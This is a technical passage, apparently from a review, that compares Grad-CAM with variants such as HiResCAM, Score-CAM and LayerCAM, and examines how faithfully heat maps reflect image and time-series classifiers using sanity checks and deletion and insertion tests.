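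A smooth, large highlight can also be in the wrong place. In chest CT scans, Grad-CAM maps made it look as if a network had based two lung findings on the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens, but a doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps could have rejected the network for a fault it did not have.

### When more layers follow

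The proof covers only one fully connected layer. VGG-16 has three, with ReLUs between them, so the gradient at one cell can depend on the values in other cells.

Suppose two cells, a and b, both have the value 2, and the later layers compute ReLU(a + b − 3). The score is 1 and both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM assigns 2 to each cell. But setting either cell to zero would lower the score by only 1, because the ReLU would then output 0. The map adds up to 4 rather than 1 because it leaves out the constant −3 inside the ReLU.

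A cell can also get a zero even though it affects the score. If the later layers compute ReLU(a − b), with a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 0 and both gradients are 0. The map is blank, although b stops a from affecting the score.

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) proved in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* that in a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, the products of gradients and feature maps add up to the class score, apart from a term that comes from such constants. They measured this term on 1,000 images in several well-known networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-101. It was large at early layers but small on average at the last layer that still had positions. HiResCAM's total at that last layer is therefore usually about right, even in deeper classifiers, but there is no guarantee that the map divides the total correctly among the positions.

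One part of the guarantee holds for any number of layers. If a cell has no connection to the class score, its gradient is exactly zero, and so is its HiResCAM value. Grad-CAM can give such a cell a nonzero value, as in the third cell of A.

For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend a network that ends in one fully connected layer. They recommend explaining its predictions with CAM if global average pooling comes before that layer, and with HiResCAM if it does not.

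### Salience where the network receives nothing

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested how much this matters in networks trained on real photographs. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, they built networks that cannot use the bottom of the picture, so any salience there has to be wrong.

They began with a theorem about a very small network, which has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, then max pooling and a single linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the bottom half of the feature maps are all zero. The filters and the remaining weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, as they might be before training. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the underlying image patch is not completely black, including in the bottom half. Their lower bound on this value grows with the brightness of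 the patch and the number of filters.

This result depends largely on the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM. With random weights, the weighted sum of the feature maps is as likely to be negative as positive, so its average over many random networks is zero. The ReLU discards the negative values, and the average of what is left is above zero. The theorem therefore shows that Grad-CAM has no mechanism for keeping the unseen half dark, and that activity in the image is enough to light it up. It doesn't show that Grad-CAM tends to highlight the unseen half more than the rest, or that every random network has a bright spot there.

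Training could in principle change this. The researchers cite work showing that some networks stay close to their random starting weights during training, but they did not rely on that work and also trained a realistic network.

This second network resembles VGG-16. Its last convolutional layer produces 14 × 14 feature maps, and the researchers permanently set to zero every weight that connects the lower nine rows to the classifier. The receptive fields of the upper five rows still reach well down into the picture, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24%) cannot influence the output.

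The network learned to classify ImageNet photographs nearly as well as an unrestricted copy. The right class was among its five best guesses for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the copy. Its best guess was right for 66.5% of the images, compared with 71.5% for the copy. Most objects in ImageNet photographs are near the centre, which probably explains why accuracy fell so little.

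The researchers then made two sets of 100 test pictures, with one animal in the visible part of each picture and another of the same class in the strip. They made the first set by replacing the bottom of one photograph with the bottom of another. For the second, they had an image generator draw one animal above another, which avoids a seam. These pictures are a harder test than ordinary photographs because the strip contains the kind of thing the feature maps respond to.

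A map's score is the square root of the sum of its squared values in the strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole picture and multiplied by 100. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on the spliced photographs and 21.6 on the generated pictures. A perfectly even map would score 49. Because taking the square root inflates small shares, a score of 22.7 means that only about 5% of the squared salience lies in the strip. Grad-CAM therefore mostly highlighted the visible animal, but the correct score was 0, and a person looking at the picture could not tell which highlights were spurious.

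HiResCAM scored 0.0 on both sets because the blocked cells have zero gradients. But it had the opposite problem: its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, including a wide band that the network could use through the receptive fields of the upper cells. The maps were correct about cells but misleading about pixels. Removing the average does not fix this, because stretching a feature map to the size of the input still treats each cell as if it depended only on the patch directly beneath it.

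### How the variants set their weights

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to Grad-CAM's channel weights. Most still apply one weight to a whole feature map. Every method that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested, except HiResCAM, put some salience in the strip. The table gives each method's unnormalised map for the four-cell example and its average score for the strip in the spliced photographs.

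| Method | Source of the weights | One weight per feature map? | Map for A = (1, 2, 3, 2) | Score in the unseen strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | Yes | (0.5, 1, 1.5, 1) | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | Yes | (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4) | 28.8 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, weighted by the cell values | Yes | (0.375, 0.75, 1.125, 0.75) | 23.8 |
| Score-CAM | Class score after masking the input with the feature map | Yes | (1, 2, 3, 2) | 19.9 |
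| Ablation-CAM | Drop in class score after setting the feature map to zero | Yes | (1, 2, 3, 2) | 21.0 |
| LayerCAM | Positive part of each cell's gradient | No | (1, 2, 0, 0) | Not tested |
| HiResCAM | Each cell's gradient | No | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 0.0 |

After normalisation, the maps in the first five rows are all the same.

**Grad-CAM++** is meant for pictures that contain several objects of the same class. It ignores negative gradients and multiplies each positive gradient by its own coefficient, computed from second and third derivatives, before adding them up. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, checked these coefficients in VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs and found that nearly all were close to 1/2. If the coefficients are all equal, they cancel in the normalisation, and the method reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set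 to zero.

They also found errors in the derivation. It tries to determine many coefficients from a single equation per class, for example, and treats them as constants when they depend on the feature maps. In a few cases the denominator of the formula came so close to zero that a coefficient went beyond −1,000,000. Lerma and Lucas accept that Grad-CAM++ often scores better than Grad-CAM, but they credit the removal of negative gradients. (The four-cell example is too small to show the coefficients settling near 1/2; there they are 0.1.)

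**XGrad-CAM** is the method that Fu and colleagues built on their result about sums. They wanted the map to add up to the class score, and they wanted each feature map's share of that total to match the drop in score when the feature map is removed. Their solution is to average the gradients with more weight on cells that have large values:

αₖᶜ = Σᵢ (Aᵢᵏ / Σⱼ Aⱼᵏ) × ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵢᵏ

In the example, this is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1)/8 = 0.375, and the map adds up to 3. XGrad-CAM has the same total as HiResCAM for every feature map, but it spreads this total over the positions in proportion to the cell values, so the individual shares can be wrong even when the total is correct. In the example, the third cell again gets the largest share.

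**Score-CAM** (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights feature maps without using gradients. It stretches each feature map to the size of the image, scales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so that only the regions where the feature map is high stay visible. The network then classifies each masked image, and a softmax over the class scores across the feature maps gives the weights.

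The Score-CAM paper argues against gradients partly through an example with three feature maps. Grad-CAM gave the largest weight to a map that responded to an animal's head, but keeping only the region that map highlighted raised the class score the least of the three. This is a fair objection to using the average gradient to measure a feature map's importance. However, Score-CAM still gives each feature map a single weight, so it can't show that the left half of a map mattered and the right half did not.

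**Ablation-CAM** sets one feature map to zero, runs the rest of the network and uses the relative drop in the class score as that map's weight. This directly measures the effect of the whole feature map, including effects that a gradient would miss. But it then distributes that effect over the cells according to their values, as XGrad-CAM does. In the example, removing A lowers the score from 3 to 0, so A gets the largest possible weight and the heat map peaks in the wrong place.

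**LayerCAM** does drop the single weight. Like HiResCAM, it multiplies each cell by its gradient, but it first sets negative gradients to zero. A cell with no connection to the score gets a zero, so LayerCAM would also have kept the strip's cells dark. However, it loses the evidence against the class. For the two feature maps in the previous section's example, it gives (0, 1.2, 3.2, 0.8), while HiResCAM gives (−2, 0.6, 3.2, 0.8). The second cell looks twice as important as it should because LayerCAM leaves out A²'s negative contribution to the score there.

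### Where the methods stand in 2026

It is still common to give each feature map a single weight. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), which proposes another variant, lists this as a limitation of existing methods, which typically estimate a feature map's importance from gradients pooled over all positions. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that develop or analyse such methods. It concludes that no single ranking of the methods is possible, partly because the papers measure success in different ways.

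Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recently compared heat maps under equal conditions, using brain scans with tumours and photographs from PASCAL VOC. They computed every map at the deepest convolutional layer. One of their measures is lift, the share of a map's salience that falls on the target divided by the target's share of the image, so an even map has a lift of 1. Another is the overlap percentage that Draelos and Carin used, with the threshold fixed at half the map's maximum.

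| Method | Lift, brain tumours | Lift, photographs | Overlap, photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 1.63 | 34.81 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.76 | 1.40 | 42.75 |
| LayerCAM | 1.67 | 1.37 | 39.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 1.53 | 37.75 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.65 | 1.14 | 14.98 |

HiResCAM has the highest lift on both datasets but scores lower than three of the other methods on overlap. The annotated objects in the photographs cover 44% of the image on average, and a diffuse map fills a large box better than a concentrated map does. This fits the crowd workers' impression that Grad-CAM's highlights are bigger.

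XGrad-CAM's poor result may be due to how the researchers applied it. Its formula divides by the sum of a feature map's values, which works well when they are all positive. The researchers used EfficientNets and took the values before the last activation function, where some are negative and the sum can come close to zero. LayerCAM's maps deserve some caution because they hardly changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

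All three columns measure localisation, so they don't show which map is the most faithful. The results for SVD-Fusion CAM, the researchers' own method, show how far localisation and faithfulness can diverge. The method keeps only the few strongest spatial patterns in the gradients, so its detail falls between Grad-CAM's flat pattern and HiResCAM's full detail. At a single layer, it reached a lift of 2.19 on the tumours, higher than HiResCAM, even though it discarded more than 30% of the gradients' energy.

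## Tests of whether the map reflects the model

For a network trained on real photographs, nobody knows what the correct heat map looks like, so researchers test Grad-CAM indirectly. They check whether its maps locate objects or help people, or they change the network or the image and measure the effect. The results are mixed, and a good result is sometimes only weak evidence about the network.

### Finding objects

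Selvaraju and colleagues first tested Grad-CAM on ImageNet's localisation challenge, in which a program has to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Their program computed the Grad-CAM map for VGG-16's predicted class, kept the pixels above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. An answer counts as an error if the class is wrong or the box overlaps too little with the annotators' box.

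With one guess per photograph, the localization error was 56.51% for Grad-CAM, 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for the pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues. With five guesses, CAM had a slightly lower error than Grad-CAM, at 45.14% against 46.41%. Grad-CAM's small lead at one guess came from the classifier rather than the maps. CAM needs a rebuilt VGG-16, which misclassified 33.40% of the photographs, compared with 30.38% for the original. Among the photographs that each network classified correctly, CAM placed the box correctly about 64% of the time and Grad-CAM about 62%.

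Grad-CAM can therefore find objects about as well as CAM, without retraining. But a box around a dog would have counted as correct even if the network had recognised the dog by its lead.

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value falls inside the annotated object. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for the five most probable classes. They also counted a hit if a class was absent from the photograph and its map stayed below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, and the earlier method c-MWP scored 60.30%. The rule about absent classes makes the test harder, because a method can't do well by highlighting the same object for every class. However, the test still compares the map with the picture rather than with the network.

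### What people can tell from a map

Selvaraju and colleagues also showed 43 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers pictures made from photographs that each contained two kinds of object, and asked which of the two each picture was meant to show. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right about half the time, so even the Guided Grad-CAM pictures often left people unsure. The study covered 90 combinations of photograph and class and did not test the plain Grad-CAM map.

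In another study, 54 workers compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16. They saw a picture from each network for a photograph that both had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. The workers favored VGG-16 by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so they could identify the better network from the pictures alone. However, they may simply have trusted the tidier pictures, and the networks' different designs may affect how tidy their pictures look.

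The most convincing practical result came from a network trained to tell doctors from nurses. It reached only 82% accuracy on test images, and its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, taken from an image search, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, which then reached 90% on a more balanced test set. Balancing the photographs might have improved accuracy regardless of what the maps showed, so this doesn't prove that the maps were faithful. It does show that the maps can help people spot a possible bias, which they then have to check.

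### Agreement with occlusion maps

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps, which record how much the class score drops when a patch covers each part of the image. They ranked the positions in each map and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Across 2,510 photographs, the average correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods.

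A correlation of 0.254 is very low. Its square, about 6%, is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. Guided backpropagation achieved two thirds of that correlation, although a later check showed that its pictures depend very little on what the network has learned. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation, 0.261, and failed the same check.

Occlusion maps are not a perfect reference either. If a model needs only one ear to identify a cat and the photograph shows two, covering either ear barely changes the score, so the occlusion map leaves out both. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from flaws in the occlusion maps. Even so, a correlation this low supports only the claim that Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion somewhat better than the other methods did.

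### Randomising the network

A heat map that explains a network has to depend on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on back to the input. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. For Inception v3, a large image network, this took 17 steps. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the others as trained.

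In a separate test, new networks were trained on images whose labels had been shuffled. Such networks can memorise their training images, and these matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but they do no better than chance on new images. If a map looks the same for one of these networks as for a properly trained one, it can't be showing how images relate to their labels.

Grad-CAM's maps changed in both tests, so the researchers judged that it passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was randomized.

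Grad-CAM reacts because randomising only the layers after the feature maps changes the channel weights, although the feature maps stay the same. In the earlier worked example, the feature maps (0, 2, 4, 2) and (4, 2, 0, 0) had channel weights of 0.5 and −0.25, and the heat map peaked in the third cell. If randomisation changes the weights to −0.3 and 0.4, the weighted sum is (1.6, 0.2, −1.2, −0.6). After the ReLU and normalisation, the heat map is about (1, 0.13, 0, 0), with its peak now in the first cell.

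Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the result of guided backpropagation, whose sharp outlines come largely from the image itself. Changing the Grad-CAM map changes which areas are bright or dim, but not the outlines. Adebayo and colleagues found that such pictures looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

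Edges can appear in a gradient map without any learning. In a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter outputs are above zero. That pattern is the same throughout an evenly coloured area, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on how similarity is measured. One measure, SSIM (structural similarity index), compares local patterns of brightness. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, and two smooth maps can look alike locally even when they highlight different places.

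Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map reflects the model. A program that used the network's weights to generate random dots would pass, since new weights would give new dots, but the dots would explain nothing. The test is not designed to catch the error described in the previous section, where Grad-CAM maps highlighted a strip of the picture that the network could not use.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failing such a test can be misleading too. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network may well resemble the map for a random one. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. On this task, the guided backpropagation maps for the trained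 network clearly differed from those for a random network.

In another task, Yona and Greenfeld put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph after training, but highlighted both with a random network. Plain pixel gradients also passed these tests. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to tell useful methods from each other. They did not test Grad-CAM, but their argument makes its 2018 pass less impressive, because guided backpropagation failed in 2018 and passed once the task changed.

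The check still works well for detecting methods whose maps do not depend on the classifier. In the 2026 comparison by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, maps from Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM barely changed when the researchers randomised the classifier. This is unavoidable for Eigen-CAM because it extracts the strongest shared pattern in the feature maps and does not use the class score. LayerCAM uses gradients, but only positive ones, so its map may stay close to a plain sum of the feature maps whether the weights are trained or random.

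### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed the deletion and insertion tests in 2018. If a map highlights the pixels that matter to the model's prediction, the class probability should fall quickly as the deletion test removes the most salient pixels.

Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and the software removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. With a good map, the probability might fall to 0.3 after the first quarter and to 0.1 after the second, then stay there. The area under this curve is 0.25. With a poor map, the probability might stay at 0.9 after the first quarter, then fall to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, for an area of about 0.63. For insertion, which restores the most salient pixels first, a larger area is better.

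The area also depends on the network and the images. Some networks lose confidence as soon as a few pixels are missing, so any map gets a good deletion score. A control that removes or restores pixels in random order provides a useful comparison. Three studies from 2026 used such a control for Grad-CAM, with conflicting results.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) used wafer maps, which mark the defective chips on a silicon disc. Its networks sorted the maps into nine classes, such as a ring of defects or a scratch. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) used photographs of 38 hand signs. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) used photographs of healthy and diseased vegetable plants, mostly of their leaves.

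| Images and network | Removed pixels become | Deletion: map | Deletion: random | Insertion: map | Insertion: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer maps, ResNet-18 | Zero | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| Wafer maps, DenseNet-121 | Zero | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| Hand signs, small network | Blurred | 0.081 | 0.211 | 0.888 | 0.605 |
| Plants, small network | Blurred | 0.340–0.356 | 0.225 | 0.925–0.932 | 0.902 |

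(The ranges for plants cover both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.)

On wafer maps, Grad-CAM did no better than random order in the deletion test. On hand signs, it did clearly better than random order in both the deletion and insertion tests. On plants, it did slightly better than random order in the insertion test but clearly worse in the deletion test.

Mandal and colleagues consider insertion the more informative test for their images because a leaf fills most of the frame and signs of disease are spread across it, so removing one compact area leaves plenty of evidence. This is plausible, but random order already scored 0.902 on insertion, which left little room for improvement. The advantage over random order was at most 0.03 on insertion, while the disadvantage on deletion was at least 0.115. These numbers seem to be weak support for the conclusion that the highlighted region carries the evidence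 the network uses.

### Why the results conflict

The studies of hand signs and plants got opposite results on deletion, although they share two authors, use similar small networks with just under 300,000 parameters, test 200 images each and replace removed pixels with blurred ones. The images are therefore a more likely reason for the difference than the network or the replacement method. A signing hand takes up a small part of the photograph, so one compact highlight can cover most of the evidence, which it can't do on a leaf with spots all over.

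The random control adds to this difference. Random order removes scattered pixels, which damages fine texture across the whole image, whereas Grad-CAM order removes one solid patch after another. The removed areas therefore differ in shape as well as location. A fairer control would keep the shape and change the location, for example by using the map of another photograph.

The result of that control is easy to guess for the ResNet on wafer maps, because Jia and colleagues found nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every wafer, whatever the defect. The DenseNet's maps also tended to highlight one corner, usually a different one. Both networks had a balanced accuracy of about 90%, so they must have been using something that varied from wafer to wafer. The researchers checked that the gradients were not zero and that they had used the class score before the softmax, which makes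 a programming error less likely.

The coarseness of the heat maps probably explains much of this. In their standard form, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 shrink each side of an image by a factor of 32 before the last convolutional layer. The wafer maps were 64 pixels wide, which would leave a grid of only 2 × 2 cells. Such a heat map can do little but rank the four quarters of the wafer. The heat map for hand signs had 14 × 14 cells. Jia and colleagues also tested Swin-Tiny, a Transformer that keeps its feature maps arranged in space, and report a 2 × 2 grid for it. Its Grad-CAM maps scored 0.440 on deletion against 0.475 for random order, again a small difference.

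Jia and colleagues propose more broadly that a method works better the more directly it uses the operations that produce a network's decision. Their main evidence is ViT-Tiny, a Transformer that divides the image into small patches and uses attention to pass information between them. A method that traces this attention through all the layers scored 0.221 on deletion, far better than the 0.480 for random order. Grad-CAM scored 0.492 on the same network. However, the Grad-CAM map in their published example was blank, so it gave no meaningful order in which to remove pixels. The result is therefore a poor test of Grad-CAM when it has usable feature maps.

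The evidence in the wafer maps was not especially hard to find, since RISE scored 0.091 on deletion for the ResNet and 0.130 for the DenseNet. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the two tests, hides random parts of an image thousands of times and gives more salience to the parts that were visible when the model's predicted probability was high.

On MVTec AD, which contains photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects, the order reversed. Grad-CAM scored 0.413 for the ResNet and 0.671 for the DenseNet, while RISE scored 0.886 and 0.938. These images were 256 pixels wide, so the same standard networks would have 8 × 8 cells in their last layer. That fits the explanation based on coarseness, but the networks were also pretrained on ImageNet and distinguished only two classes, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

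What replaces the removed pixels also matters a great deal. Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test on wafer maps with blurred pixels instead of zeros:

| Network and method | Deletion, zeros | Deletion, blurred |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The attention method fell from clearly best to second worst, and Grad-CAM on the ResNet took first place. Zero stands for the background in a wafer map, so it removes a defect completely, but blurring a small cluster of defects can leave enough of it for the network to recognise. However, zeros may also produce an image unlike anything the network saw in training, and its confidence may then fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. Deletion scores from studies that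 use different replacements are therefore not comparable, even if the method is the same.

Sample size explains less. The wafer comparison with random order used 198 images. Scores for individual wafers varied so much that each average is uncertain by about 0.02, so the ResNet's advantage of 0.012 could easily be chance. But about 200 images are enough to detect a difference as large as the one for hand signs, because an average of 200 scores between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most about 0.035.

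Jia and colleagues trained each design three times, and the ResNet's average deletion score stayed between 0.485 and 0.512. But they ran the random control on only one of the three networks. This is a more serious limit, because the result might differ on another network trained in the same way.

### What a good deletion score leaves open

Grad-CAM's deletion and insertion scores on the hand-sign network are good evidence that the network relied on the region around the hand, but a highlight there cannot distinguish the shape of the sign from the person making it. When Ahmed and Syfullah retrained the network and tested it on people it had never seen, its accuracy was 85.18%, compared with 96.37% when the same people could appear in both training and test photographs. This suggests that the original network relied partly on the looks or habits of particular signers.

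The maps also did little to explain mistakes. In five misclassified photographs, the maps for the correct sign and the predicted sign fell on the same hand. The predicted sign's map was somewhat broader, but the grid was too coarse to separate individual fingers, and two signs can differ only in the position of one finger.

Ahmed and Syfullah also measured how far the network's confidence fell when they masked the photograph with the map, leaving mainly the highlighted parts visible. The average drop was 53.71% for Grad-CAM and 97.40% for Grad-CAM++. They take this as a sign that the broader Grad-CAM maps are more faithful. But this measure favours large highlights, since a map that was bright everywhere would leave the photograph unchanged and cause no drop. Grad-CAM also beat Grad-CAM++ on the deletion score (0.081 against 0.110) and the insertion score (0.888 against 0.774), and these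 results better support their conclusion.

### Better localisation and better accuracy

In their October 2026 study of brain scans, described in the background section, Akter and colleagues found that training a network to produce better-placed maps did not generally make the maps more faithful. This suggests that localisation and faithfulness do not necessarily go together. Their results for individual tumour types also show why one score is not enough, because two tests meant to measure faithfulness can disagree. For meningiomas, the extra training worsened the insertion score from 0.96 to 0.90 but improved the deletion score from 0.69 to 0.41.

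Maps can score poorly on localisation but well on faithfulness, as those for pituitary tumours did. In the network without the extra training, the map's peak fell inside the tumour in 7.13% of cases, and 3.21% of the salience lay there. Yet these maps had the best deletion score of the three tumour types, 0.07. They also had the best score when the researchers removed whole regions at a time, 0.91, where higher is better. One explanation is that the network used something outside the tumour and the maps correctly showed it. Another is that the network stops predicting this class when almost any part of the image is missing. A random control would help distinguish between these explanations, but Akter and colleagues do not report one.

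Jia and colleagues found a similar split on the photographs of manufactured objects. ViT-Tiny's attention maps overlapped most with the annotated defects but had the worst deletion score of the four networks, 0.770. The ResNet's Grad-CAM maps overlapped about half as much but had the best deletion score.

A more accurate network does not seem to guarantee more faithful maps either. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, published in November 2026, Göller, Amjad and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny on each of ten sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They evaluated the networks trained on three of these sets, using ten versions of each network from different stages of training, for a total of 90. The versions' accuracies ranged from about 10% to 80%. For each version, they measured how well the salience of image parts correlated with the change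 in the prediction when those parts were removed. For Grad-CAM, this correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three designs.

According to the study's summary, faithfulness improved during training in the two more complex designs. This improvement was found with two measures that the researchers applied only to CRAFT, a method that explains predictions through learned concepts. The 90 states also come from only nine training runs, so they are not 90 independent tests.

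As VGG-16 and, to a lesser degree, ResNet-50 became more accurate, their Grad-CAM maps concentrated on fewer pixels and became more sensitive to small changes in the image. A person could easily take the tighter highlights for better explanations, although the measured faithfulness had not improved.

Göller and colleagues also ran three automated versions of the randomisation check. Grad-CAM's scores were zero or close to it throughout. The researchers attribute these scores, which would normally be excellent, to a known problem with applying these measures to gradient-based methods, and consider the measures unsuitable for Grad-CAM.

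High accuracy does not rule out deliberate deception either, because people can alter a model to produce misleading maps without changing its accuracy.

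## Grad-CAM along a time axis

The tests so far used images. Grad-CAM uses the same arithmetic on a signal, with one axis instead of two, but a map over time is easy to misread and even harder to test than a map over an image.

### From cells to time steps

Suppose each feature map in the chosen layer has Z cells, in order of time. As before, Grad-CAM averages the gradients over these cells to get one channel weight per feature map, adds up the weighted feature maps cell by cell and applies the ReLU. This gives one value, Lⱼᶜ, for each cell j. (The "channels" in "channel weight" are feature maps, not the channels of a sensor.)

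The software then stretches the Z cells to the T time steps of the input. On the scale of the cells, time step s falls at position u = (s − 0.5) × Z/T + 0.5. If u lies between cells j and j + 1, linear interpolation gives that step the value

(j + 1 − u) × Lⱼᶜ + (u − j) × Lⱼ₊₁ᶜ

With 12 cells and 50 time steps, step 20 is at position 5.18, so its value is 82% of cell 5 plus 18% of cell 6.

### What a peak at step 20 can mean

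An example network takes signals of 50 time steps and has three blocks, each with a convolution of kernel size 3 followed by pooling by two. The convolutions add a zero at each end of their input, so they don't shorten it.

| Layer | Cells | Input steps each cell sees | Steps between neighbouring cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 50 | 3 | 1 |
| Pooling 1 | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Convolution 2 | 25 | 8 | 2 |
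| Pooling 2 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Convolution 3 | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Pooling 3 | 6 | 22 | 8 |

Each layer widens the receptive field by (kernel size − 1) × the spacing of its input cells. The third convolution's input cells each cover 10 time steps and are 4 steps apart, so its output cells each cover 10 + 2 × 4 = 18 steps. The last pooling layer adds another 4.

In a map from the third convolution, a peak at step 20 comes from cell 5, which covers roughly steps 18 to 21 after stretching. But that cell's value depends on steps 10 to 27. In a map from the last pooling layer, the peak comes from cell 3, which depends on steps 10 to 31. The peak therefore means that something between steps 10 and 27 (or 31) supported the class, not necessarily that the network relied on step 20. It could be a spike at step 12, either alone or followed by a dip at step 25.

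Steps in the middle of a cell's receptive field usually influence it more than steps at the edges. If all the filter weights were equal and the pooling layers took averages, each of steps 16 to 21 would have nine times as much influence on cell 5 as step 10 or 27. Trained filters may not follow this pattern.

Interpolation makes the curve look more precise than it is, because all 50 values come from 12 numbers. Two events can show up as separate peaks only if a lower cell lies between them, so their peaks have to be at least about eight steps apart.

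Leaving out the pooling makes the map finer but doesn't tie each cell to a single time step. The fully convolutional network that Wang and colleagues used for the first CAMs on signals had no pooling before the global average, so its maps had one cell per time step. Its three layers had kernel sizes 8, 5 and 3, so each cell still depended on 14 time steps of the input.

### Edges and repeating signals

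The first cell of the third convolution covers only steps 1 to 11, and the rest of its receptive field is padding. A filter processes the added zeros in the same way as measured ones. If a recording starts at a steady 7, the rise filter (−1, 0, 1) outputs 7 at the first position, as if the signal had jumped from zero. High salience at either end of a signal may therefore come from the padding. The same can happen in the middle of an input if someone has padded short recordings with zeros to make them all the same length.

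Repeating signals cause a different problem. Suppose a feature map has 20 cells and responds with a 1 to every heartbeat. A recording with four beats gives an average of 0.2, and one with eight beats gives 0.4, so a network with global average pooling can recognise a fast heart rate from this average alone. The Grad-CAM map will highlight every beat. A doctor might look for something wrong with the shape of the beats, even though the evidence was the number of beats. For an irregular rhythm, the evidence is the intervals between beats, and a single cell can only respond to an interval if its receptive field is long enough to include both beats.

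### Recurrent networks

Grad-CAM needs feature maps in which each cell depends on a limited stretch of the input. A purely recurrent network has no such maps because it processes the signal one step at a time and carries forward a summary of earlier steps. So its state at step 20 may reflect an event at step 3.

Hybrid networks, which put recurrent layers on top of convolutional ones, do have usable feature maps. However, the recurrent layers can treat early and late cells very differently, and Grad-CAM loses that difference when it averages the gradients. In *SignalGrad-CAM*, a paper on a software package for signals, Pe, Buonocore and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on one recording of a person giving a thumbs-up. The two methods gave almost identical maps for two purely convolutional networks but different maps for two hybrids. The result comes from only one recording,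 but it is what one would expect if the gradients vary more between cells in the hybrids.

### When, but not in which channel

The first layer of an ordinary one-dimensional network adds up the readings from all sensor channels, so a 6 in a feature map could come from 6 + 0, 0 + 6 or 3 + 3 in two channels, and no later step can separate them. Software that colours the original signals with such a map therefore gives every channel the same colour at a given time step.

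CAM scores time steps but not individual input channels, which is a serious limitation for recordings of movement. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024) applies CAM to rehabilitation exercises and gets one score per time step for the whole skeleton. *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two badminton strokes, a smash and a clear. CAM highlights a time window for each stroke but doesn't show which aspect of the movement distinguishes them.

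The review *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes studies that used Grad-CAM to find important sensor channels as well as important times. An ordinary one-dimensional map doesn't distinguish between channels, so either the network has to keep them separate or another method has to identify the important ones.

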